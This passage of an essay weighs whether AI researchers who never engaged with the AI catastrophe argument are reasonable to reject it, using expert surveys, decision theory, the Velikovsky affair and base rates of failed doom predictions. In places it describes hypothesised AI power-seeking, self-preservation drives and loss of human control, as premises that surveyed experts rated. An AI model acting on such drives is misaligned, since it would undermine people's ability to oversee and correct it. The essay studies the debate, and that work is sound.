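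Some of the other answers sound more dismissive. Grace's team asked 671 people how far others' concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", so more than half attributed the concerns largely to misunderstanding. But the team did not specify whose concerns they meant. Respondents might have been thinking of Bostrom or of people who know AI only from films, and Grace's team suspect that the answers reflect a low opinion of the public's understanding.

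Respondents were more sympathetic to a specific version of the concern. They read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is close to the catastrophe argument's second premise. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

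Respondents had more doubts about the third premise, that some systems will seek power over people. Grace's team asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. A researcher can form that opinion from experience of AI without having read any argument for or against it.

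To test whether the people who replied were unusual, Grace's team looked up public details of 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part, but those who did answered much like everyone else, with 59% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, 48% did. None of this suggests that a perfect sample would have produced a median near zero, though demographic checks can't detect people who stayed away because of their opinions.

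The age of the data is a bigger problem. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon". In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. In the survey that Sandle reported on in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but we shouldn't assume that researchers who had barely thought about the subject in 2023 would give the same answers now.

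### Knowing the vocabulary

People can easily say they have thought about something, so it helps to test their knowledge. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked people how well they knew four terms from AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 (10%) took part.

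| Term | Rough meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue what people want | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling systems more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Most goals give a system reasons to seek things like self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what a wiser, better-informed humanity would want | 77% |

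Field wrongly writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. More than 37% had heard of it, because 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for fitting a model by minimising its average error on the training data. Most people who train models do this all the time. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. At least 14% of the sample must have accepted something like that idea while knowing next to nothing about the term.

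The people who lacked the vocabulary also didn't reject the whole subject. In the full sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if none of the others knew about instrumental convergence, nearly two-thirds of the people who didn't know about it must have agreed. That statement is easy to agree with, though. In the same sample, 43% thought that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

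Field found that people who knew less tended to worry less. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two move in perfect opposition, and 0 that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring −0.23 gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. This is a weak link, although Field calls it strong in the conclusion.

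The link between knowledge and worry may be weaker still among ordinary researchers. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two steps higher than everybody else did, I roughly calculate that this alone would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated in the rest of the sample.

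### Does reading cause worry, or worry cause reading?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. If so, Ruth might change her "no" after a weekend reading Carlsmith. But people who already find the idea alarming are more likely to spend a weekend on it. Grace and her colleagues likewise say that those of their respondents who think a lot about the subject may do so because they are concerned.

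This second possibility makes the sceptics' position look a little better. If researchers who find a short version of the argument plausible go on to read more, then many of those who never read more found it implausible. Their lack of engagement would reflect a small amount of doubt about what they had heard in a headline or a conference conversation, informed by some knowledge of AI.

Only an experiment can separate the two explanations, and Field ran one. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings: Russell's short account of the alignment problem, an essay by Bill Joy that mostly concerns other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article that discussed blocking malicious uses of AI and did not mention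 extinction.

People moved slightly towards concern after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts resist changing settled worldviews, but the experiment could equally have been too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that size, Field could reliably have detected the effect of a warning only if it moved opinions about three-quarters of a point more, on a five-point scale, than the WIRED article did. Very few people change their minds that much in the five minutes the reading took.

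Some of them did explain what put them off. One participant complained that the passage's author had extrapolated "naively from a graph", and that if trends could predict the future, the participant would be a very rich investor. Whatever this person thought beforehand, they now had an objection that someone could answer.

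## Decide whether not reading the argument was reasonable

Field's participants read for five minutes because Field asked them to. Nobody has asked Ruth, and she has her own work on hearing aids to do, so most people would forgive her for never reading Bostrom. Some would also say that because she didn't need to read the argument, she is entitled to think it false.

Having a good reason not to read an argument is different from having a reason to think it is wrong. If you are late for a train and throw away a letter unopened, you may have made a good decision, but you haven't learned that the letter was unimportant. If the envelope said "You may already have won!", throwing it away was also a good decision, and you did have a reason to think the letter was unimportant. A journal's referee may be sure from the summary that a paper is wrong and still have to read it, because she agreed to review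 it.

### What reading is worth

I. J. Good, the statistician on Alexander's list of worried researchers, published a proof in 1967 that free evidence never hurts in expectation. Torsell (2024) puts it more exactly in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*: in a standard version of decision theory, a coherent person always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in a note he never published, and Hosiasson published an early form of the argument in 1931.

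Suppose you are thinking of buying a second-hand car, and there is a one in five chance that it is a dud. You gain £1,000 if it is good and lose £3,000 if it isn't, so buying is worth 0.8 × £1,000 − 0.2 × £3,000 = £200 on average. Walking away is worth nothing, so you would buy. Then a friend who is a mechanic, and never wrong, offers to look at the car for free. Now you will buy only if she approves, which makes the deal worth 0.8 × £1,000 = £800. Her look is worth £600 to you. It could not be worth less than nothing, because at worst you can do what you were going to do anyway. In general,

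average value of the best choice after looking ≥ value of the best choice without looking

and the two sides are equal if nothing you might find would change your choice.

If she charges £700, you should turn her down, but you will have learned nothing about the car, which still has a one in five chance of being a dud. Reading Carlsmith would take Ruth a weekend, so Good's theorem does not imply that she must do it. If she decides it isn't worth the time, she still has whatever opinion she had before.

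The theorem also assumes that people weigh evidence correctly and start with definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under the plausible decision theories for imprecise beliefs, the theorem does not extend to people who have such beliefs. Ruth would be one of them if she could only say that the risk is somewhere between nothing and 20%. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that even the original theorem may be false. They advise people to make their actions depend on the answer to a question, and to look at the evidence first only as a way of doing that.

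Ruth might fairly say that nothing she does depends on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, because she would be shrinking speech models either way. That is a good reason not to read the argument, and it would be just as good if the argument were correct.

### Two screens

She also hears far more claims than she could check. Krueger, who compiled the list of dismissive rules of thumb, concedes that machine learning researchers who have never considered AI risk may on some level be right not to, because hearing an argument out uses up the time they were trying to save.

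Suppose a large department receives 20,000 unsolicited claims. One in 200 is sound, and each takes five hours to check. The department could check them all or use a screening rule that takes no time to apply. Good and poor rules both pass 5% of the unsound claims, but a good rule passes 90% of the sound ones and a poor rule passes only 30%.

| | No screen | Good screen | Poor screen |
|---|---|---|---|
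| Claims checked | 20,000 | 1,085 | 1,025 |
| Sound claims found | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Hours per sound claim found | 1,000 | 60 | 171 |
| Sound claims among the rejects | none rejected | 10 of 18,915 | 70 of 18,975 |
| Chance that a reject is sound | none rejected | about 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 270 |

If finding a sound claim is worth 300 hours of the department's time, checking every claim is a waste, but checking only those that pass a screen is worthwhile, whether the screen is good or poor. Checking the rejects would take about 9,500 hours per sound claim after the good screen and about 1,400 after the poor one, so the department is right not to check them in either case.

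It may believe different things about the two piles. The good screen rejects 95% of unsound claims and 10% of sound ones, so an unsound claim is 9.5 times as likely to be rejected as a sound one. The poor screen rejects 95% of unsound claims and 70% of sound ones, so the ratio is less than 1.4. Someone using the poor screen can still say that a rejected claim is almost certainly unsound, but she could have said nearly the same before screening it. Her confidence comes from knowing at the start that only one claim in 200 is sound, and anyone who already knows that learns very little from her rejection.

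The starting figure may be too low for the catastrophe argument, which has more distinguished supporters than most claims the department receives by post. If the argument began with a one in five chance of being sound, that chance is still about 1 in 39 after the good screen rejects it, and about 1 in 6 after the poor one does. If reading a claim takes five hours and the department is willing to spend up to 300 hours to find a sound one, it should read the argument whichever screen rejected it.

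Some screens don't test whether an argument is sound. One commenter on Krueger's list had stayed away from AI safety for years, mainly because it is hard to do good work without quick feedback on whether the work is succeeding. That is a sensible way to choose a research topic, but it applies equally whether the warning about AI is true or false, so it doesn't change how likely the warning is to be true.

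### When the claim is about extinction

Perhaps Ruth should read the catastrophe argument even if her screen is good, because a sound warning of extinction would be worth more than 300 hours. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,900 that the argument is sound, and that if it is, her reading it would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, her reading would save eight lives on average if the argument is sound, or about 0.004 lives after allowing for the chance that it isn't. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, five hours of reading is worth $42,000.

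If we change one in a billion to one in a trillion, the reading is worth $42. Nobody can say which of the two is closer to the truth for a specialist in hearing aids.

Calculations like this one invite the objection called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that Bostrom later retold. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. You refuse, because he is almost certainly lying. He raises the offer to a thousand years of happy life, then to a quadrillion. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can name a prize so big that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Hardly anyone thinks you should hand it over, which suggests that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes. Krueger lists Pascal's mugging among the dangers of considering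 arguments about AI risk.

People who worry about AI usually reply that the probability isn't tiny. Half of Grace's respondents put it at 5% or more, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. This is a good answer about the probability of catastrophe, but the smallest number in Ruth's calculation was her chance of making a difference. Voting is a better comparison for that. One vote hardly ever decides a national election, yet few people think voters are falling for a Pascal's mugging, because the small chances add up when millions vote. If every AI researcher decided her influence was too small to bother with, nobody would check the argument. But the field needs only some of them to check it, and Ruth can reasonably hope that others are better placed to do so.

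The mugger can also keep raising his prize, whereas an AI catastrophe threatens a fixed number of living people. But some of the argument's supporters also count everyone who might be born over the next million years, which removes that limit. The stakes, like the mugger's prize, can then be large enough to make up for almost any low probability.

The mugger also demands your whole wallet, whereas Ruth can examine the argument in stages. She can spend ten minutes on a summary, an hour on a longer version if the summary holds up, and a weekend only if the longer version does too. Reading any of it doesn't commit her to accepting the conclusion.

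I think these replies rebut the charge that it's a mistake to listen to the argument at all, but they leave the problem that anybody can easily claim enormous stakes. If 50 of the 200 claims on Ruth's desk mention the end of the world, the stakes give her the same reason to read all 50, which would take 250 hours. She needs some other way to choose between them, such as who is making the claim and whether knowledgeable people have tried to answer it. High stakes can also only give her a reason to read a claim; they don't make it more likely to be true.

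### Venus as a comet

In 1950, scientists had to decide in public how to treat a claim that most of them thought absurd. Macmillan was about to publish *Worlds in Collision* by Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist whom astronomers had barely heard of. He claimed that a comet broke off from Jupiter around 1500 BC, parted the Red Sea, fed the Israelites with carbohydrates from its tail and finally became the planet Venus. Steven Shapin, who tells the story in the London Review of Books, says the book stayed on the American bestseller lists for months.

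Macmillan was also a leading publisher of science textbooks. Scientists, notably at Harvard, organised a letter-writing campaign against the book and threatened to boycott Macmillan's textbooks. They kept up the pressure after publication until the company passed the book to another publisher. The book's editor lost their job. A scientist who had written a cover blurb and planned a planetarium show lost his museum post and never held a scientific job again.

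In *Minds in Chaos*, a partisan account that favours Velikovsky, Juergens complains that prominent scientists were indignant about Velikovsky's book before it came out. Most of them can only have known it then from advance publicity in magazines. Some of the book's supporters had read no more than that. According to *Velikovsky's Worlds in Collision* (2012), the columnist George Sokolsky attacked the boycott and called the work a "fantastic book" after reading extracts in Collier's.

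The astronomers had good grounds both for not reading the book and for disbelieving it. Velikovsky's account of the planets required electromagnetic forces that don't exist, and a comet's tail can't drop oil and manna on a desert. A summary was enough to show this, because it contradicted things they already knew. But they had no good grounds for the boycott, since a reason for not reading a book yourself isn't a reason to stop other people from reading it. Einstein, whom Velikovsky often visited, called the book "crazy" and thought pressing a publisher to suppress it was evil.

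The best-known defence of this kind of quick rejection is by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) makes plausibility the first test for any contribution, because cranks and bunglers would otherwise swamp the journals. In his example, from 1947, the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up far more energy to a metal wire than anyone thought possible. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating, and he concluded that they had missed nothing.

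Polanyi (1967), in *The growth of science in society*, extended the defence to Velikovsky's critics. In his view, scientists judge plausibility tacitly, from long experience they can't fully put into words, so anyone who demands that they refute Velikovsky point by point misunderstands how they knew he was wrong.

During the First World War, Polanyi developed a theory of adsorption, the way gases stick to solid surfaces. It was right, but other scientists rejected it for decades. His former student Roberts, in *Michael Polanyi*, remembers him saying that it could have ended his career and that he wasn't allowed to teach it at Manchester. Roberts recalls that around 1960 two scientists rediscovered the theory and were warmly received until somebody pointed out that it was Polanyi's rejected theory. They stood by it, and the field finally accepted it. Polanyi still defended the scientific community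 that had rejected him. He thought that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good work, but that without its discipline, cranks and dabblers would take over.

His generosity is impressive, but his two examples are awkward together, because the physicists who dismissed Rayleigh and the chemists who dismissed Polanyi presumably felt equally sure. Jha (1995), in *Michael Polanyi's Integrative Philosophy*, recounts a related problem raised by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who asked how, on Polanyi's account, one could tell a real discovery from a cherished speculation that comes to nothing. Polanyi relied on the traditions and authority of science to catch mistakes, which took more than 40 years in the case of adsorption.

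A researcher who finds an argument implausible can't tell from that feeling whether she screens arguments well or badly. She can't tell from her record either if she never checks what she rejects. The Harvard Crimson's *Some Should Not Be Heard* (1977), a review of a book about Velikovsky, criticizes Isaac Asimov for this mistake. Asimov argued that nobody needs to take scientific heretics from outside the profession seriously, because they are never right. The reviewer answered that since nobody takes them seriously, Asimov could hardly know. The reviewer preferred the sociologist Norman Storer's argument that rejecting such claims out of hand makes better use of scientists' time. Storer's argument can be correct even if a few of the outsiders are right, so it can't show that any particular outsider is wrong.

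### Knowing that an argument misleads

Ruth might say that, besides being short of time, she knows the catastrophe argument is wrong. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends people who say this kind of thing. He says you are open-minded towards an argument only if you would be willing to lower your confidence after spending time on it, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. Most people are not open-minded in that sense about Zeno's ancient argument that nothing moves, because they know that things move even if they can't say which step fails.

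Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, sets out his case in three steps:

1. You can sometimes know that a disputed claim is true even when you can't fault an argument against it.
2. When you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you normally shouldn't drink it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it persuade you.

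Fantl argues that if you know an argument's conclusion is false, you know the argument is misleading and should disregard it. He means this to cover real controversies, including vaccines and who shot Kennedy. You might still engage with such an argument to win over an audience or understand a friend, but if engaging would achieve nothing of that kind, you needn't do it. Someone who complains that you haven't dealt with their argument therefore also has to show that you don't know what you claim to know.

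It is easy to show that most non-engaged AI researchers can't use Fantl's permission. Ruth can use it only if she knows that advanced AI won't cause extinction or permanent loss of control. Someone who gives those outcomes a 5% chance, the median even in Grace's low-thought group, doesn't know that. A firm doubter who would answer 0% may qualify if she is right and has good enough grounds. Fantl admits that people can misuse his principle by wrongly thinking they know. He compares it to the rule that you can serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, which is true but dangerous if the cook is wrong about whether the dish contains peanuts. He says little in his book about how to tell when you know.

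Fantl also thinks that amateurs can sometimes dismiss an apparently flawless argument more easily than experts can. An amateur can tell herself that the argument looks convincing because she doesn't understand the field, and that an expert would find the flaw. Nathan Ballantyne doubts this in *Let Me Think About It More*. According to Fantl, one of Ballantyne's worries is that if an expert facing the same argument ought to lose confidence, the amateur should too. Fantl replies that it depends on what else the amateur knows, but he grants that she may lose her knowledge if she learns that an expert looked for the flaw and couldn't find one. Ruth is an expert on compressing models but close to an amateur on instrumental convergence, and she has learned something similar, because she knows that Hinton and Bengio are worried.

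Being certain that an argument is wrong can even be a reason to read it. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, McCormick argues against Fantl that engaging with arguments you know to be misleading can be fruitful, especially when false and harmful beliefs are spreading. A doubter who thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from real harms therefore has a reason to study the argument for extinction risk and explain what is wrong with it.

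### Not trusting yourself with an argument

Other people decline to read because they are afraid of being talked into something. Scott Alexander describes his own case in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, another of Velikovsky's books, and thought it obviously correct. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, and went on to read the rebuttals to those. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who each had apparently overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, couldn't have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would simply believe the professors.

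He calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to you as true ones, then the fact that an argument sounds convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and you keep the probability you had before you heard it. Good's theorem doesn't help you here, because it assumes that you will weigh what you read correctly. If you won't, reading can leave you worse off even when it takes no time or effort.

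But Alexander goes further than his reasoning allows when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right. His reasoning only supports keeping your old probability. If Ruth thought there was a 20% chance of catastrophe before somebody started explaining instrumental convergence to her, learned helplessness would be a reason for her to stay at 20%.

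Alexander uses the policy only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people need it more widely, because otherwise any smooth talker could persuade them of anything. He mentions Pascal's mugging as an argument that even the cleverest people he knows neither refute nor act on. But he adds that people who lack this defence, though more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, are also the only ones who can find out that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

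The policy worked for Alexander because he could rely on archaeologists who had done the reading. A member of the public who feels unable to judge the argument about AI would naturally rely on AI researchers such as Ruth. If Ruth also feels unable to judge it and relies on her colleagues, someone still has to have studied the argument, and the people who have studied it disagree about it.

### Whether builders have to look

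So far we have considered only the harm that skipping the argument does to the person who skips it, or to a public of which she is a tiny part. Some people think this leaves out the main point, which is that those who build a dangerous technology owe it to everyone else to find out how dangerous it is.

The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford told a story that supports them. A shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship doubts that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he convinces himself that it is safe. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths when the ship sank, and said he would have been just as guilty had it arrived. The passengers carried the risk and couldn't inspect the hull, and the owner could have kept the ship in port. An engineer who helps decide how to train the most capable AI models is in a similar position. His decisions can depend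 on whether the catastrophe argument is right, and the people who would suffer if he is wrong have no say in them. Ruth is more like someone who makes cushions for the ship's cabins and doesn't decide whether it sails.

Unlike the shipowner, who stifled his doubts, an engineer who has seen only headlines may have none to stifle. Krueger thinks that machine learning researchers shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from somebody they respect, but he isn't sure that a few headlines about Elon Musk oblige them to do anything. In 2026 an engineer at a leading AI company would struggle to claim that he had seen only headlines, because more than a thousand employees of such companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* and some of them probably work with him.

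He might say instead that his company has a safety group to examine the argument for him. That is a fair answer only if the group really does study the argument and can stop a model it thinks unsafe, just as a shipowner can rely on a surveyor who has the power to keep the ship in port. He might also object that a duty to look has no end, since a vaccine maker would have to read every pamphlet against vaccines. But the duty can be limited to examining the strongest case against what he is building, whether or not he ends up agreeing with it, and looking again when something important changes.

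If the engineer ignores the argument, he is more to blame than Ruth, who had little reason to read it. But blame doesn't affect how much their opinions count as evidence. If neither has read anything and both tick "no", you can't tell whose answer is better informed from which of them should have read more.

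## Test the appeal to failed predictions of doom

Ruth may have ticked "no" because people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Many people who dismiss the catastrophe argument give some version of this reason. It is a better reason than the idea sounding silly, because it is based on a record anyone can check.

The strongest version of the rule combines two claims. Every prediction that the world would end by some date now past has failed, and most alarms about new technology have turned out to be exaggerated. algon33, in *the doomers were right*, lists the usual examples: television would destroy people's ability to read, coffee shops would destroy the social order, machines would put textile workers out of work and, according to Socrates, books would harm people's memories. On this argument, the world has done well despite them all, so the warning about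 AI will very probably prove wrong too.

### Turning a record into a number

To use a record like this, you choose a reference class, which is a set of past predictions similar to the new one, and count how many came true. Then you turn the count into a probability and adjust it for whatever is unusual about the new prediction.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple way to get the probability, called the rule of succession. If s out of n past cases came true, then

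chance that the next one comes true = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

If your bus was late on 3 of the last 8 mornings, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 4/10, or 40%, that it will be late tomorrow. Laplace assumed that before you have seen any buses, every rate of lateness from never to always is equally likely. The rule therefore gives 50% for the first morning and never gives exactly 0% or 100%.

If a historian finds 200 religious prophecies of the end of the world whose dates have passed, and none came true, the rule gives the next one a chance of 1/202, or about 0.5%. If she finds 1,000, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Since none succeeded, the answer depends only on how many failures she finds and whether she counts them as separate cases. If most of the preachers calculated their dates from the same few verses, she has mainly learned that those verses are a bad guide to the future. If the 200 prophecies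 rest on only eight separate ideas, the rule gives 1/10.

*red teaming existential risk from ai* argues for an even lower figure, because the base rate for human extinction is zero and any estimate of the threat from technology should start there. This can't be meant literally, since odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. Laplace's rule gives a more usable number. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, so the rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 2,002. But for nearly all of that time people had no weapons more dangerous than spears, so the figure has little bearing on new inventions.

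People compare the catastrophe argument to religious prophecy, and the two do resemble each other. In both, a being of enormous power may arrive soon, and we will get paradise if we prepare properly and perish if we don't. But the argument also resembles a story about a society meeting strangers with much better technology, and many societies that met European invaders fared about as badly as their gloomiest members could have feared. Resemblance alone therefore doesn't settle whether to judge the argument by the record of failed prophecies or by the record of such meetings.

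### The argument from coffee

Alarms about technology resemble warnings of AI catastrophe more closely than prophecies do, at least in subject. According to algon33, Yann LeCun compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee, Scott Alexander criticised the comparison and Daniel Jeffries defended it.

Alexander used the name "coffeepocalypse" for the argument that people who worry about AI are wrong because people once worried about coffee and were wrong. He couldn't see how anyone found it convincing, and compared it to arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. Everyone already knew that history included at least one false alarm. A person looking for one would find it whether or not AI is dangerous, so the coffee story has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

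Perhaps the story is only meant to remind listeners of a long list of similar panics. Alexander answered that there is also a long list of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco and lead in petrol. Anyone who appeals to the first list has to show that it is longer than the second, and hardly anyone tries. He admitted that his own side makes the same mistake. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one, but this only shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which everyone already knew.

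Counting technology panics would be difficult. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), ordinary people began to see technological progress as a major force around the 1860s. If so, the worries of Socrates and of the kings who distrusted coffee houses don't count as popular panics, and there have been fewer such panics than the usual list suggests. It is also hard to tell which alarms were false. The kings feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them. Textile machines did put weavers out of work.

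If a fair-minded historian examined 20 panics and judged that three did about as much harm as people had feared, Laplace's rule would put the chance of the next panic doing so at 4/22, or 18%. These figures are invented, but any real count would probably include a few fears that came true, and even a few would raise the estimate well above 0.5%.

Hopeful predictions about technology also fail. Palladium describes Benjamin Franklin watching early hot air balloons and realising that air power would one day transform war. But he also hoped it might convince rulers of the folly of war. A general distrust of predictions about technology therefore gives no special support to the prediction that AI will be harmless.

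### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, searched for and counted false alarms among warnings that scientists and regulators had taken up. It appeared in 2013 in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The first volume had consisted entirely of cases where governments ignored a warning that proved correct. Its editors had asked industry for examples of governments acting on a warning that proved false, but no suitable ones emerged.

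They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, mostly from four works, including books whose titles and themes were hostile to health scares. They then checked what scientific panels had since concluded. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and there was later at least 67% confidence in the evidence that the suspected danger did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
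|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments missed.

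Their result depends heavily on their definition, though, which counts a scare as a false alarm only if a regulator acted on it. This excludes the scare about the MMR vaccine, although large studies found no link with autism. It also excludes coffee, which is on the list for a supposed link with pancreatic cancer. The definition makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but someone who wants to know how often alarms are false would count both cases.

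Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, responds to *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), the journal article in which Hansen, Tickner and a colleague first assessed the 88 cases. He approves of the idea of counting cases, but objects that they called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. In some cases they treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and in others they treated a statistical association as proof of a cause. He argues that even a risk that doesn't exist could pass as real under such criteria, which might explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

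The effect of these disputes is easy to calculate with Laplace's rule.

| Way of counting | Real | False | Chance that the next alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the "real" and "false" cases | 28 | 4 | 85% |
| Add the unregulated alarms to the false ones | 28 | 15 | 64% |
| Treat everything except the real risks as false | 28 | 60 | 32% |
| Do the same, and reject half of the real risks too | 14 | 74 | 17% |

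Even the last row, which is harsher than the evidence justifies, is far above the figure for prophecies. The sample should also make alarms look worse than they are, because it consists of cases that critics picked out as false, including global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer. But critics have little reason to write about an alarm that scientists quickly examined and dropped, so the list probably leaves out many false alarms of that kind.

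None of this makes an AI catastrophe 85% likely, or even 17%. The 88 cases mostly involve pollutants, medicines and food, and a risk counted as "real" may be much smaller than the one people feared. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as real because it harmed some highly sensitive forests, though most forest ecosystems were not known to be suffering. If AI turned out to do only similarly limited harm, the catastrophe argument would still be wrong.

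Swine flu shows another difficulty with counting failed predictions. In early 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Experts unanimously advised President Ford to go ahead with mass vaccination, and 40 million Americans were vaccinated before reports of a rare nerve disease stopped the programme. The experts had good reasons to think a pandemic might come, although it never did. If a doctor says there is a 10% chance of a pandemic, a winter without one doesn't prove her wrong, and the same goes for people who say there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. A prediction that the world will end on a particular day is much easier to disprove.

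The closest class would be scientists' warnings that a technology could wipe out humanity, but there are very few of these. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) discusses three that concern particle colliders. Physicists considered whether a collider might cause the vacuum to collapse, turn the Earth into strange matter or produce a black hole that would destroy it. None of this has happened, so Laplace's rule gives the next such warning a 1/5 chance of coming true. That figure isn't credible because, with only three cases, it comes mostly from Laplace's starting assumption.

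Physicists had a better reason to think colliders were safe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays with more energy than any collider would reach in the near future had been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues think this argument contains a mistake. If they are right, the record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence than it seems.

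### Extinction leaves no witnesses

The supposed mistake is to forget that nobody could have been left to observe a correct prediction that everyone would die. If a preacher announces that everyone will die on Tuesday, anyone alive on Wednesday will find that he was wrong.

Ćirković and colleagues illustrate this with a supervolcano that has a one in two chance of erupting in a given period and leaves people a one in ten chance of survival. Among 1,000 such planets, about 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the other 500. Geologists on the 550 planets with survivors therefore find traces of an eruption on 50, or 1 in 11. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, every living geologist would find a clean record, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories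 that nobody can observe. They conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates, based on history, of how likely an event is if it would certainly wipe us out.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The geologists don't know the true chance and are trying to work it out from the record. Suppose their record covers 11 periods, with one eruption, which people survived. If the chance of an eruption in each period is p, the probability of that exact history is

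p × (1 − p)¹⁰ × 0.1

This probability is about 72 times as high if p is 1 in 11 as if p is 1 in 2. The 0.1 for surviving the eruption is in both figures, so it cancels out. The geologists should therefore trust their record after all, because frequent deadly eruptions would very probably have killed them by now.

Thomas argues that survivors can learn from having survived, though not in every case. If David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, he would have learned a lot. To decide which case is more like ours, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She sees that life on Earth has lasted a long time and infers that events which would end it are rare. An Earthling who knows the same facts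 about volcanoes should agree with her.

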